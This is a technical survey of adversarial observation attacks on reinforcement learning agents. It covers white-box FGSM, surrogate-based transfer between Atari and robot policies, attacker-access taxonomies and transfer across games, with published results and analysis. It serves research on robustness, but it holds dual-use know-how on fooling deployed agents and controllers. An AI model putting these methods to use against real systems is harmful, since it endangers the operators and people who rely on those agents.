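# Black-box and transfer observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents

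## Observation attacks and what the attacker knows

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more of them. An observation attack is a small change to what a trained agent sees, chosen to make the agent act badly. Early attacks mostly relied on a full copy of the agent's neural network. A black-box attacker works without that copy and instead trains a stand-in network, eavesdrops on the agent, feeds it test inputs, or studies recordings. These methods require very different amounts of access.

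### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, sends the agent an observation. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to action probabilities. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. In most Atari games, the return is the score. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, but attack experiments mostly report the undiscounted sum.

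Many of the victims, the agents under attack, were trained with one of four algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values, which estimate the discounted future reward if the agent takes a given action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Its policy picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learn action probabilities directly. PPO and TRPO limit how far one update can move the policy. A3C also trains a critic, a network that estimates how good each situation is. PPO usually has a critic too, and some attacks exploit the victim's critic as well as its policy.

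The standard test environments are a set of Atari 2600 games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) presented the first attack on trained policies at test time. Each policy received the last four frames of the game in greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, so the network's input was 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The other common targets are simulated robots, mostly in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A robot's action is a list of real numbers, whereas an Atari agent chooses among a few joystick moves. The robot's observation is either a short list of measurements or a camera image.

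### What the attacker changes

An observation attack adds a perturbation δ to the victim's input s, so the victim receives s + δ, but does not alter the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalized this setup as one in which the agent chooses its action from the perturbed observation while the environment transitions from the true state. The victim's weights stay fixed throughout.

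A perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the victim's action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) points out that an attack achieves nothing at a step where the victim would have taken the same action anyway. If the action does change, the rest of the episode may go differently. In Pong, for example, the paddle moves the wrong way while the ball continues on its real path.

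The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. Most attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel or coordinate may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of their absolute values. To compare the three, Huang and colleagues set each limit to the norm of a perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε, which is ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1. On the Atari input with ε = 0.01, these limits are 1.68 and about 282. An ℓ1 attacker can therefore turn 282 values from black to white, about 1% of the input. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

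Perturbation budgets can be compared only if they use the same scale. When pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving a frame in that format erases a perturbation of 0.001. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later attack on agents that see through a camera, allows 8/255, or about 0.031. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets from 0.003 to 0.20 depending on the task, but measures them in the raw units of each observation coordinate, so a budget of 0.05 there isn't comparable to 0.05 on an Atari screen.

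### How the attacker computes a perturbation

The usual starting point is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and J for the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from that label. The gradient ∇ₛ J gives how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

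Frames of Pong don't come labelled with the correct move, as images in a classification dataset come labelled with the correct class. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the victim is good at its task and used its preferred action as the label y. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to that action, so raising the loss makes the victim less likely to take it.

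Attacking DQN takes an extra step because the agent picks the action with the largest value. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker therefore uses a softmax in its own computation to turn the action values into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input, while the victim still picks the action with the largest value. Robots with continuous actions have no small set of actions to choose from, so some attackers instead maximise the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the perturbation.

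Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to within ε of the original input. Schott and colleagues estimate that it needs tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes per observation.

Tiny changes to each pixel matter because their effects add up. Suppose a policy chose between "up" and "down" in Pong by a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs, with weights averaging 0.01 in absolute size. Moving every pixel by ε = 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.8. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "up", those odds fall by a factor of about 17, enough to take the probability of "up" from 90% to 35%. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that with n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows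 with the number of pixels even if ε, the cap on each pixel's change, stays the same.

Random noise has a much smaller effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. In the same example, if every weight had size exactly 0.01 and each pixel moved by 0.01 up or down at random, the typical shift would be about 0.017, which is 168 times smaller. Researchers therefore usually compare an attack with matched random noise, meaning random perturbation of the same budget. Real policies are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the arithmetic to carry over. The success of a method as crude as FGSM is decent evidence for that.

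FGSM pushes the victim off its preferred action without accounting for how the new action affects the return, so the change may not be harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) therefore defines a direction as harmful if a small step along it sharply reduces the return, while a random step of the same length leaves the return about the same.

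### Kinds of access

The gradient in FGSM depends on the victim's weights θ. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights and can compute the gradient exactly. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on another network and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also affects the victim. The other network may be a surrogate, which is a policy trained to stand in for the victim, or a proxy model, which is trained on a related task such as predicting the next frame. A zeroth-order attack uses only the victim's outputs to search for a perturbation or estimate the gradient.

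Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted twelve attacks, ten of them on observations, by whether the attacker needs the victim's architecture, its weights, or the ability to query it. A query is one evaluation of the victim on an input the attacker chose. Their white-box attacks need all three. Among the black-box attacks, imitating the victim and estimating its gradients both need queries, while FGSM transferred from a surrogate is listed as needing none of the three. The transfer attack does require the victim's original training environment, as the paper's text acknowledges, but the table has no column for this and so makes the attack look less demanding than it is.

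Giving an attacker access to the training environment is a strong assumption, because a copy of the simulator and its rewards lets the attacker train as many surrogates as the computing budget allows. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) considered such unlimited access rather unrealistic and studied attackers without it.

Knowing the victim's architecture helps an attacker much less than knowing its weights. Huang and colleagues consider one attacker who knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings but not its random starting weights, and another who does not know the algorithm or settings either. Xiao and colleagues also tested surrogates with the victim's architecture and with a different one.

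The attacker may see the value of every action, the probability of every action, or only the action the victim takes. The imitation attack of Xiao and colleagues records the values of all actions, which gives the attacker far more information per frame than the chosen action alone would. An attacker who only eavesdrops cannot choose the victim's inputs, and so learns its responses only to situations that come up anyway. Attacks also differ in when they query the victim. SEBA sends queries throughout the attack's training phase but none during the attack itself, so its designers count queries in the two phases separately.

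An attacker who sees the victim's rewards can learn what the victim is trying to do. In the work of Inkawhich and colleagues, an eavesdropper who cannot see rewards has no direct way to tell whether the victim is winning or losing. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes a black-box attacker with much more access, who sees every reward and the victim's response to every state, and has a replica of the environment.

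An attacker can use recordings instead of interacting with the victim. Fan and colleagues use recorded observations and actions from 20 episodes of safe behaviour, which need not come from the victim. Their attacker still trains in an environment matched to the task and collects task rewards there.

The only assumption common to all observation attacks is that the attacker can modify the victim's input. How an attacker would gain this access in a deployed system is a separate question. The access may also be partial. For example, an Atari agent's input includes three earlier frames, which the agent may have stored before the attacker could change them. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore assume in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the attacker can read the victim's memory but not rewrite it.

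An attacker may also be able to change observations without reading them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) presents attacks on teams of cooperating agents with and without read access. The Misalign attacker sees the agents' observations but not their actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then perturbs the observations to make those predictions fail, so that the agents lose their shared picture of the situation. The Hadamard attacker cannot read the observations. It adds a different fixed-size pattern to each agent's input, knowing little beyond the number of agents and the size and range of their observations.

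The table below extends the taxonomy of Xiao and colleagues with columns for the environment, rewards and recordings. Every attacker in the table can modify the agent's input.

| Attack | Weights | Architecture | Training environment | Victim's outputs | Rewards | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM, Huang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | all | no | no |
| Transfer between Atari policies, Huang and colleagues | no | in one variant | yes | none | from own training | no |
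| Transfer between games, Korkmaz | only of a policy for another game | no | another game's | none | another game's | no |
| Imitation, Xiao and colleagues | no | no | no | action values, by query | no | no |
| Snooping, Inkawhich and colleagues | no | no | no | actions in some variants, by eavesdropping | in some variants | observations |
| Finite differences (gradient estimates), Xiao and colleagues | no | no | no | scores, by query | no | no |
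| SEBA, Huang, Jin and colleagues | no | no | yes | actions, by query before the attack | yes | no |
| Universal perturbation, Tekgul and colleagues | yes | yes | no | all, from a copied network | no | one episode |
| Demonstrations, Fan and colleagues | no | no | yes, task-matched | none | from own training | 20 safe episodes |
| Misalign, Andam and colleagues | no | no | no | none | no | observations |
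| Hadamard, Andam and colleagues | no | no | no | none | no | no |

The universal perturbation, one fixed δ added to every observation, is unusual among these attacks. Tekgul and colleagues compute it from the victim's weights, so it is a white-box attack, but once δ is computed, the attacker needs no further computation for each frame.

Papers use "black-box" to describe attackers with different kinds of access. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker knows nothing about the victim's policy but can interact with the clean environment. In SEBA, black-box access includes querying the victim, while Andam and colleagues allow neither queries nor interaction with the environment. They rank attackers on a single scale, where less knowledge makes an attack more plausible, harder to design and typically weaker. This scale suits their own cases but not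 several rows of the table. The attacker in Fan and colleagues needs a training environment but never has to watch the victim beforehand, while an eavesdropper in Inkawhich and colleagues has to watch the victim but needs no environment. Which attacker is more plausible depends on whether the simulator or the data link is easier to access.

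## Transfer between separately trained Atari policies

An attacker who can run the victim's game but does not have the victim's weights can train a surrogate on that game, compute FGSM perturbations on the surrogate, and add them to the victim's screen. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2017, when there was good reason to think it might fail. Researchers knew that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. But those classifiers learn from a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement learning agent gathers its data by playing. Its algorithm, and even its random starting weights, affect which situations it meets during training. Two policies for the same game could therefore rely on different features of the screen, and a perturbation aimed at one policy's features might not affect the other policy.

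### The 2017 experiment

Huang and colleagues trained policies on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they ran DQN, TRPO and A3C five times from different random starting weights, for 60 policies in all. They kept only policies that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations, and at most three for each game and algorithm. This avoids testing attacks on weak policies, whose scores have little room to fall. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified, so there was no second policy to use as a surrogate. Each result is the victim's average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

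Training one policy took about two days on a rented cloud machine, enough for 200 million steps with TRPO and A3C. Training a surrogate of the same quality costs an attacker roughly what the victim's owner paid, which was not much for these agents.

The experiment tested transfer across policies and across algorithms. In transfer across policies, the surrogate was trained with the same algorithm and settings as the victim and differed only in its random starting weights, or seed. With three policies per algorithm, there were six surrogate–victim pairs for each game and algorithm. In transfer across algorithms, the surrogate was trained with one of the other two algorithms, giving up to 18 pairs for each game and victim algorithm.

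In both conditions, the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 256 units. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well perturbations transfer between different architectures.

With ε = 0.001 under the ℓ∞ norm, the white-box attacks often cut the return by half or more. Perturbations from a surrogate trained with another seed did less damage, and those from a surrogate trained with another algorithm did even less. Transfer across algorithms still significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger ε. So different training data did not make the policies different enough to stop the attack.

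The paper plots these results as return against ε but gives no table of values, so it is better evidence for the order of the three attacks than for the size of the gaps between them. It also does not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. This matters most for transfer across algorithms at large ε, where part of an attack's effect might come from the size of the perturbation alone.

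Perturbations limited by the ℓ1 norm, which change a few pixels by a lot, were an exception to the ordering. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they did nearly as much damage when transferred across algorithms as in the white-box attack. A plausible reason is that the pixels with the largest gradients tend to lie on or near the ball, the paddles or the enemies, which any competent policy has to track. A fake ball below the real one should mislead both a TRPO policy and a DQN policy. The effect of changing every pixel slightly depends much more on how a particular network weighs the background.

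### Why partial agreement is enough

A perturbation can transfer even if the surrogate has learned rather different features from the victim. The linear Pong policy with 28,224 inputs shows why. Let wᵢ be the victim's weight on input i, so that its score for "up" is Σ wᵢsᵢ, and let vᵢ be the surrogate's weight on the same input. A white-box attacker moves every input by ε against the sign of wᵢ, which changes the score by −ε Σ |wᵢ|. An attacker with only the surrogate has to use the sign of vᵢ instead:

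change in score = −ε Σ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ)

Each term in the sum equals +|wᵢ| if the two signs agree and −|wᵢ| if they differ. Suppose that all n of the victim's weights have the same absolute size m, and that the signs agree on a fraction p of the inputs. The sum is then pmn − (1 − p)mn, so

change in score = −(2p − 1) · εmn

The white-box change is −εmn, so the transferred perturbation keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of the effect. If the signs agree on 60% of inputs, 20% of the effect remains. At 75% agreement, half remains, and at 50%, the level expected from guessing, none does. Below 50%, the attack strengthens the victim's preference for its original action. Huang and colleagues use the same linear model to motivate FGSM, but the extension to sign agreement is not part of their argument.

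A transferred attack that keeps 20% of the white-box effect is still far stronger than random noise. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the white-box attack lowers the score by about 2.8, which reduces the probability of "up" from 90% to 35%. The transferred attack lowers the score by about 0.56, which reduces the probability to 84%. Random noise of the same budget typically shifts the score by only 0.017, so the transferred perturbation is about 34 times as strong. In this example, agreement on just 50.3% of the inputs would be enough to match the typical effect of noise, because a slight bias in the right direction adds up over 28,224 pixels.

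The attacker can also make up for poor agreement by raising the budget. At p = 0.6, the transferred perturbation needs five times the white-box budget to shift the score by the same amount, for example 0.05 instead of 0.01. This fits the finding that transfer across algorithms worked better at larger ε, though larger perturbations are also easier to notice.

Real policies give some inputs more weight than others, so p in the linear model should be the fraction of the victim's total absolute weight that lies on inputs where the signs agree. Suppose 10% of the pixels carry half of the weight, and the surrogate has the right sign on 90% of those pixels but does no better than chance on the rest. The signs then agree on 54% of all pixels, and using that figure as p would imply that 8% of the effect remains. If the agreeing pixels carry typical weight within each group, 40% actually remains. Agreement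 therefore matters most on the heavily weighted pixels, which are almost the only ones the ℓ1 attack changes.

The model is seriously limited because a network's gradient changes from frame to frame and can change within the budget, so no single p describes a pair of policies. More importantly, the formula describes the victim's score for an action, while the damage depends on which action the victim takes. Suppose the victim scores "up" 0.3 higher than "down". Both the white-box shift of 2.8 and the transferred shift of 0.56 then reverse the choice, so the attacker doesn't need the weights. If the gap is 2, only the white-box attack succeeds. One changed action can also leave the agent unable to recover. The transferred attack can therefore do a much larger or smaller share of the white-box damage than 2p − 1.

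Measuring the agreement between gradients directly would help test this explanation. If the weights within each network all have the same size, 2p − 1 equals the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) examines how this similarity affects transfer between pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, keeping the gradients within each pair similar in size. Huang and colleagues measured only returns, so their results are consistent with partial agreement but don't establish it as the cause.

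### Transfer between DQNs, and its use during training

Shortly before the Atari study, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, reported transfer between two DQNs. Their agent played a version of Pong written in Python, with three actions and four 80 × 80 greyscale frames as input. They copied its network at intervals during training and drew 100 random observations from its experience memory, the store of past play from which a DQN learns. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) to compute perturbations intended to make the agent take a randomly chosen wrong action. JSMA changes the pixels that most influence the desired output.

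More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected a second DQN with a similar architecture. This was an easier test than the one Huang and colleagues ran. The second network had different weights but learned from the same experience memory as the first, so the main reason for doubting transfer did not apply. The 70% figure counts perturbed observations, not lost games, and there is no noise baseline to compare it with.

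Behzadan and Munir then used transfer to interfere with learning itself. This falls outside the usual definition of an observation attack, since the victim's weights change throughout. The attacker first trains a DQN on the negative of the game's reward, which produces a policy for losing at Pong. It also creates a replica of the victim's network with random weights, and trains the replica on the victim's observations while the victim learns. After each move, the attack runs through four steps:

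1. The losing policy picks the action it would take in the next state.
2. JSMA finds a small change to the next observation that makes the replica prefer that action.
3. The attacker shows the victim the altered observation.
4. The victim learns from it, and the replica is updated on the same experience.

The attack works because a DQN learns the value of its current action from the reward plus the highest value it predicts at the next observation. Altering that observation corrupts both the learning target and the agent's next choice. The attacker must know the reward function, the input format and roughly how often the victim refreshes the network that supplies its learning targets, but it does not need the victim's weights or exact architecture. In the experiment, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and the victim kept losing. The unattacked agent won only 51%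 of its games against a simple computer opponent after about 16 hours of training.

### Measurements on newer agents

The 2017 policies are small and old, but newer experiments also find substantial transfer. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* compares white-box FGSM with FGSM computed on a substitute policy in the Atari game Breakout. Returns are averaged over ten runs, and the last column gives the share of white-box damage, calculated from those returns.

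| Victim | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM | Share of white-box damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 | 74% |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 | 76% |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 | 75% |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 | 77% |

For every victim, the transferred attack does about three-quarters as much damage as the white-box attack, although a victim still scores more than three times as much under the transferred attack. A 75% share would require sign agreement of about 88% if damage were proportional to the shift in score, but it isn't, so the true agreement could be quite different. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of changing the seed from the effect of changing the algorithm.

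The most damaging white-box attack may not transfer best. A strategically timed attack perturbs observations only when the choice of action seems to matter most. It did less damage than FGSM when computed with the victim's weights, leaving returns of 44 to 58. When computed on the substitute, it did much more damage than FGSM, leaving returns of 68 to 70. The paper attributes FGSM's drop in effectiveness to a mismatch between the substitute's gradients and the victim's decisions, and to perturbations that overfit the substitute. Overfitting can also make iterative attacks transfer worse than single-step ones. On simulated robots, FGSM lost much of its effect when transferred, especially in the Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker tasks.

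In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four world-model agents, which learn to predict how their environment will change and train their policies on those predictions. The agents belong to the Dreamer family and differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. The task, Reacher Easy, is to move a simulated arm to a target. The researchers attacked the agents using an iterative version of FGSM with momentum and averaged the results over budgets from 0 to 0.16.

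The paper's measure, Transfer Drop, is the fraction of a maximum score of 1,000 that the victim fails to earn. Perturbations computed on the agent called Dreamer-InfoNCE gave an average drop of 0.76 to 0.77 on the other three agents, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for those computed on the original Dreamer. These figures overstate what the attack adds, because even an undisturbed agent falls short of 1,000 and noise does some harm. Across the benchmark's ten tasks of this type, random noise alone gave average drops of 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the agent. Perturbations that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward, or disturbed how certain it was about its action, transferred better than those aimed at its internal predictions.

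There is less evidence on transfer between different architectures. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that universal perturbations computed on one network also worked on networks with different architectures. Its victims are reinforcement learning agents that detect intrusions in network traffic, a task closer to classification than to playing Breakout. Xiao and colleagues compared surrogates with the same architecture as the victim to surrogates with different ones in the driving simulator TORCS, but their surrogates imitated the victim instead of learning the task separately.

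### When transfer fails

The most detailed recent comparison of transfer across seeds and algorithms is *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which covers attacks on robot policies trained by behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning copies human demonstrations without using rewards, so these policies are not reinforcement learning agents. The attack also adds one fixed perturbation to every camera image instead of computing a new one for each frame. But the study covers both of the 2017 transfer conditions and includes the noise baseline that the Atari study lacked.

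The simulated robot arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can into a bin (Can) or fit a square nut over a rod (Square). All five algorithms used the same type of image encoder, and the budget was 16/256, or about 0.06. The table gives task success rates for three of the algorithms. Vanilla BC predicts an action directly, Diffusion Policy starts from a random action and refines it in steps, and VQ-BET chooses from a learned vocabulary of short action sequences. The other two algorithms are harder to interpret because one rarely succeeded at Can or Square even without an attack, and the other was very sensitive to noise on Lift.

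| Task | Victim | Random noise | Other algorithms | Same algorithm, separately trained | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Vanilla BC | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Lift | Diffusion Policy | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Lift | VQ-BET | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Can | Vanilla BC | 0.72 | 0.01–0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Can | Diffusion Policy | 0.99 | 0.31–0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
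| Can | VQ-BET | 0.93 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Square | Vanilla BC | 0.64 | 0.04–0.63 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Square | Diffusion Policy | 0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Square | VQ-BET | 0.68 | 0.22–0.47 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

On Can and Square, perturbations usually transferred well between separately trained policies of the same algorithm. On Lift, they barely transferred to Diffusion Policy or VQ-BET, although white-box attacks cut the success of both by more than half. Lift is the easiest of the three tasks and leaves the most room for error, so a weakened perturbation may move the arm off course without making it drop the cube. The linear model leaves out this threshold effect. The policies learned from human demonstrations, not from their own exploration, so transfer can fail even without differences in self-generated data.

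Transfer also depends heavily on which policy is the surrogate. On the Square task, perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy cut Vanilla BC's success rate to 0.04, while those computed on Vanilla BC left Diffusion Policy's success rate at 0.93. A surrogate that uses the victim's algorithm isn't always the most effective. On the Can task, Kalra and colleagues found that the recurrent policy LSTM-GMM had a success rate of 0.48 under perturbations from its own algorithm but only 0.11 under those from Diffusion Policy.

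Reinforcement learning policies for simulated robots show the same asymmetry. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) measured how often adversarial states found for one policy also affected another policy for the same robot. On the one-legged Hopper, a policy trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, was vulnerable to 98% of the states found for a PPO policy, but the PPO policy was vulnerable to only 13% of the states found for the A2C policy. A gradient comparison such as cosine similarity gives the same value in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Some victims are easier to push into a different action, and some surrogates produce perturbations that work on more victims. An attacker who can't test a perturbation on the victim beforehand has little way of knowing how vulnerable that victim is.

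## Transfer between different games and altered environments

The surrogates described so far were trained on the victim's own game or task. An attacker without access to that environment has to compute perturbations on a policy trained in a different one. These perturbations should still do some damage if the victim's weaknesses come from something that many games or networks have in common, but no more than noise would if the weaknesses are specific to the victim's weights.

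### From one frame to another game

Korkmaz tested this on six Atari games by moving a perturbation further and further from the frame that produced it. The victims were double DQNs, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating action values. In every condition, the attacker finds a direction v in which a small step changes a policy's action, rescales v to a fixed ℓ2 length κ, and adds it to the victim's input. The conditions differ in the source of v:

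- **Each frame:** the attacker computes a new v on the victim for every frame, which is a white-box attack.
- **Across states:** v comes from one random frame of one episode, and the attacker adds it to every frame of another episode.
- **Across games:** v comes from one random frame of a different game and a policy trained on that game.
- **Across algorithms:** v comes from an ordinary policy, and the victim learned with a different algorithm, on the same game or another one.

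Korkmaz used two methods to find v. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest change that alters the action. It minimises c · J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖₂², where s and s′ are the original and altered frames, J is a loss that falls as the policy moves towards another action, and c balances the two terms. The elastic-net method adds an ℓ1 penalty on the change, which concentrates it in fewer pixels.

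The measure of harm is called impact:

impact = (score without attack − score under attack) / (score without attack − worst score)

The worst score is what the agent gets by taking the worst possible action in every frame, and an attack with an impact of 1 lowers the agent's score to that level. Korkmaz chose κ so that Gaussian noise of the same length would do little damage, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

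| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, each frame | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net, across states | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net, across games | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner, each frame | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
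| Carlini–Wagner, across states | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, across games | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In these experiments, attacks transferred between games, but how well depended heavily on how the attacker found the direction. Elastic-net directions from another game had an average impact of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the attack that recomputes the direction for every frame and 0.05 for noise. Carlini–Wagner directions were far less reliable. They worked across games on RoadRunner and Pong and to some extent on JamesBond, but did no more harm than noise on the other three games.

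Oddly, a fixed direction from another game can beat a white-box attack tailored to every frame. In JamesBond, the tailored perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different frames, and the agent mostly coped. The fixed direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Both methods, like FGSM, ignore how the new actions affect the score.

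In the test of transfer across algorithms, the victims were trained with SA-DDQN, which teaches an agent to keep the same action under small perturbations. Directions from ordinary policies for the same game had impacts of 0.40 on RoadRunner, 0.76 on BankHeist and 1.00 on Pong. Directions from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 respectively, while noise had an impact of at most 0.06.

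### Do the features belong to the games?

Korkmaz concludes that these directions correspond to non-robust features, which are patterns that help an agent choose good actions but can be disrupted by an imperceptible change. On this view, the features belong to the learning environment rather than to a particular network. The distribution of changed actions provides some support for this. In RoadRunner, 28% of the changed actions switched to "left" or "left and fire", compared with about 11% if they had been spread evenly over the game's 18 actions. In CrazyClimber, 71% switched to a single action.

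A linear policy shows how one perturbation direction can work in many frames. Suppose the policy scores each action a by a weighted sum wₐ · s and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose also that some action b forfeits the reward in many important frames. A step of ε along w_b raises the score of b by ε‖w_b‖². If the weight vectors are not too similar, it raises any other score by at most a fraction α of that amount. Once ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² exceeds the largest gap in those frames between the best action's score and any other, the agent takes b in all of them. As in the linear Pong example, a random step of the same length has far less effect.

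The same calculation shows a weakness in the noise control. With 28,224 inputs, Gaussian noise is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it can be harmless even to an agent that fails under almost any coherent unfamiliar pattern. Perturbations from other games would also have a high impact on such an agent, even if it shared no features with the policies that produced them. The agent might also default to one action on unfamiliar inputs, which would explain the concentrated shifts. The control therefore rules out fragility to arbitrary noise of the same size but not fragility to unfamiliar structure. A stricter control would mirror the perturbation, move it across the screen or reverse its sign, keeping its length and texture. If the mirrored version did as much harm, shared features would be a poor explanation for the transfer.

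Atari agents are fragile in this broader sense. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested them on altered versions of their own games, such as Freeway with the cars stopped or Space Invaders with the shields moved by one to three pixels. Most of the changes made the games easier or left them about as hard for people, but every type of agent performed worse over the set as a whole. Similarly, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that image changes chosen without reference to any policy were competitive with computed perturbations. Many of these alterations are much larger than Korkmaz's perturbations, so the results make the rival explanation plausible but don't show that it holds for changes that small.

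Blüml and colleagues also describe a weakness specific to one game. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's position from the paddle. Holding that paddle still while the ball approaches the agent therefore makes the agent play worse. Any agent trained on Pong could learn this shortcut, which helps explain transfer within a game but not why a pattern from CrazyClimber would disrupt a Pong agent.

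Transfer between games would have to come from something the games or the networks share. General appearance doesn't seem to explain it, since Korkmaz reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the study, that the visual similarity of two games is uncorrelated with the damage that transfers between them. The explanation could instead be the networks, since similar convolutional networks may become sensitive to similar patterns whatever game they learn. Korkmaz varied the architecture, but only among four versions of double DQN and only on Pong, where the impacts across games were 0.97 to 1.00. These results are weak evidence, because every computed perturbation in the main experiment had an impact of at least 0.95 on Pong.

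Some sensitive directions are specific to one network. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) used them to identify stolen copies of Pong and Ms. Pac-Man agents. It searched for fixed patterns that changed one policy's actions but affected five independently trained policies as little as possible. With such a pattern on screen, an exact copy nearly always chose the same actions as the original, while independent policies agreed with it less than half the time on average. The search was designed to find such patterns, so it doesn't show how common they are. But even without the requirement to limit the effect on other policies, patterns with ε = 0.05 failed to make a similar independent policy match the original's actions, except with PPO on Pong. The independent policy could still have made different mistakes and lost reward.

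Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured sensitivity more directly. The method finds the leading direction of sensitivity over a set of frames, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the leading direction from another set can replace it. Two ordinary runs of BankHeist scored 0.84, but blurring the frames in one of them lowered the score to 0.10. In Freeway, rotating the image lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.14. An attacker whose images differ from the victim's in such ways may therefore perturb them in the wrong direction.

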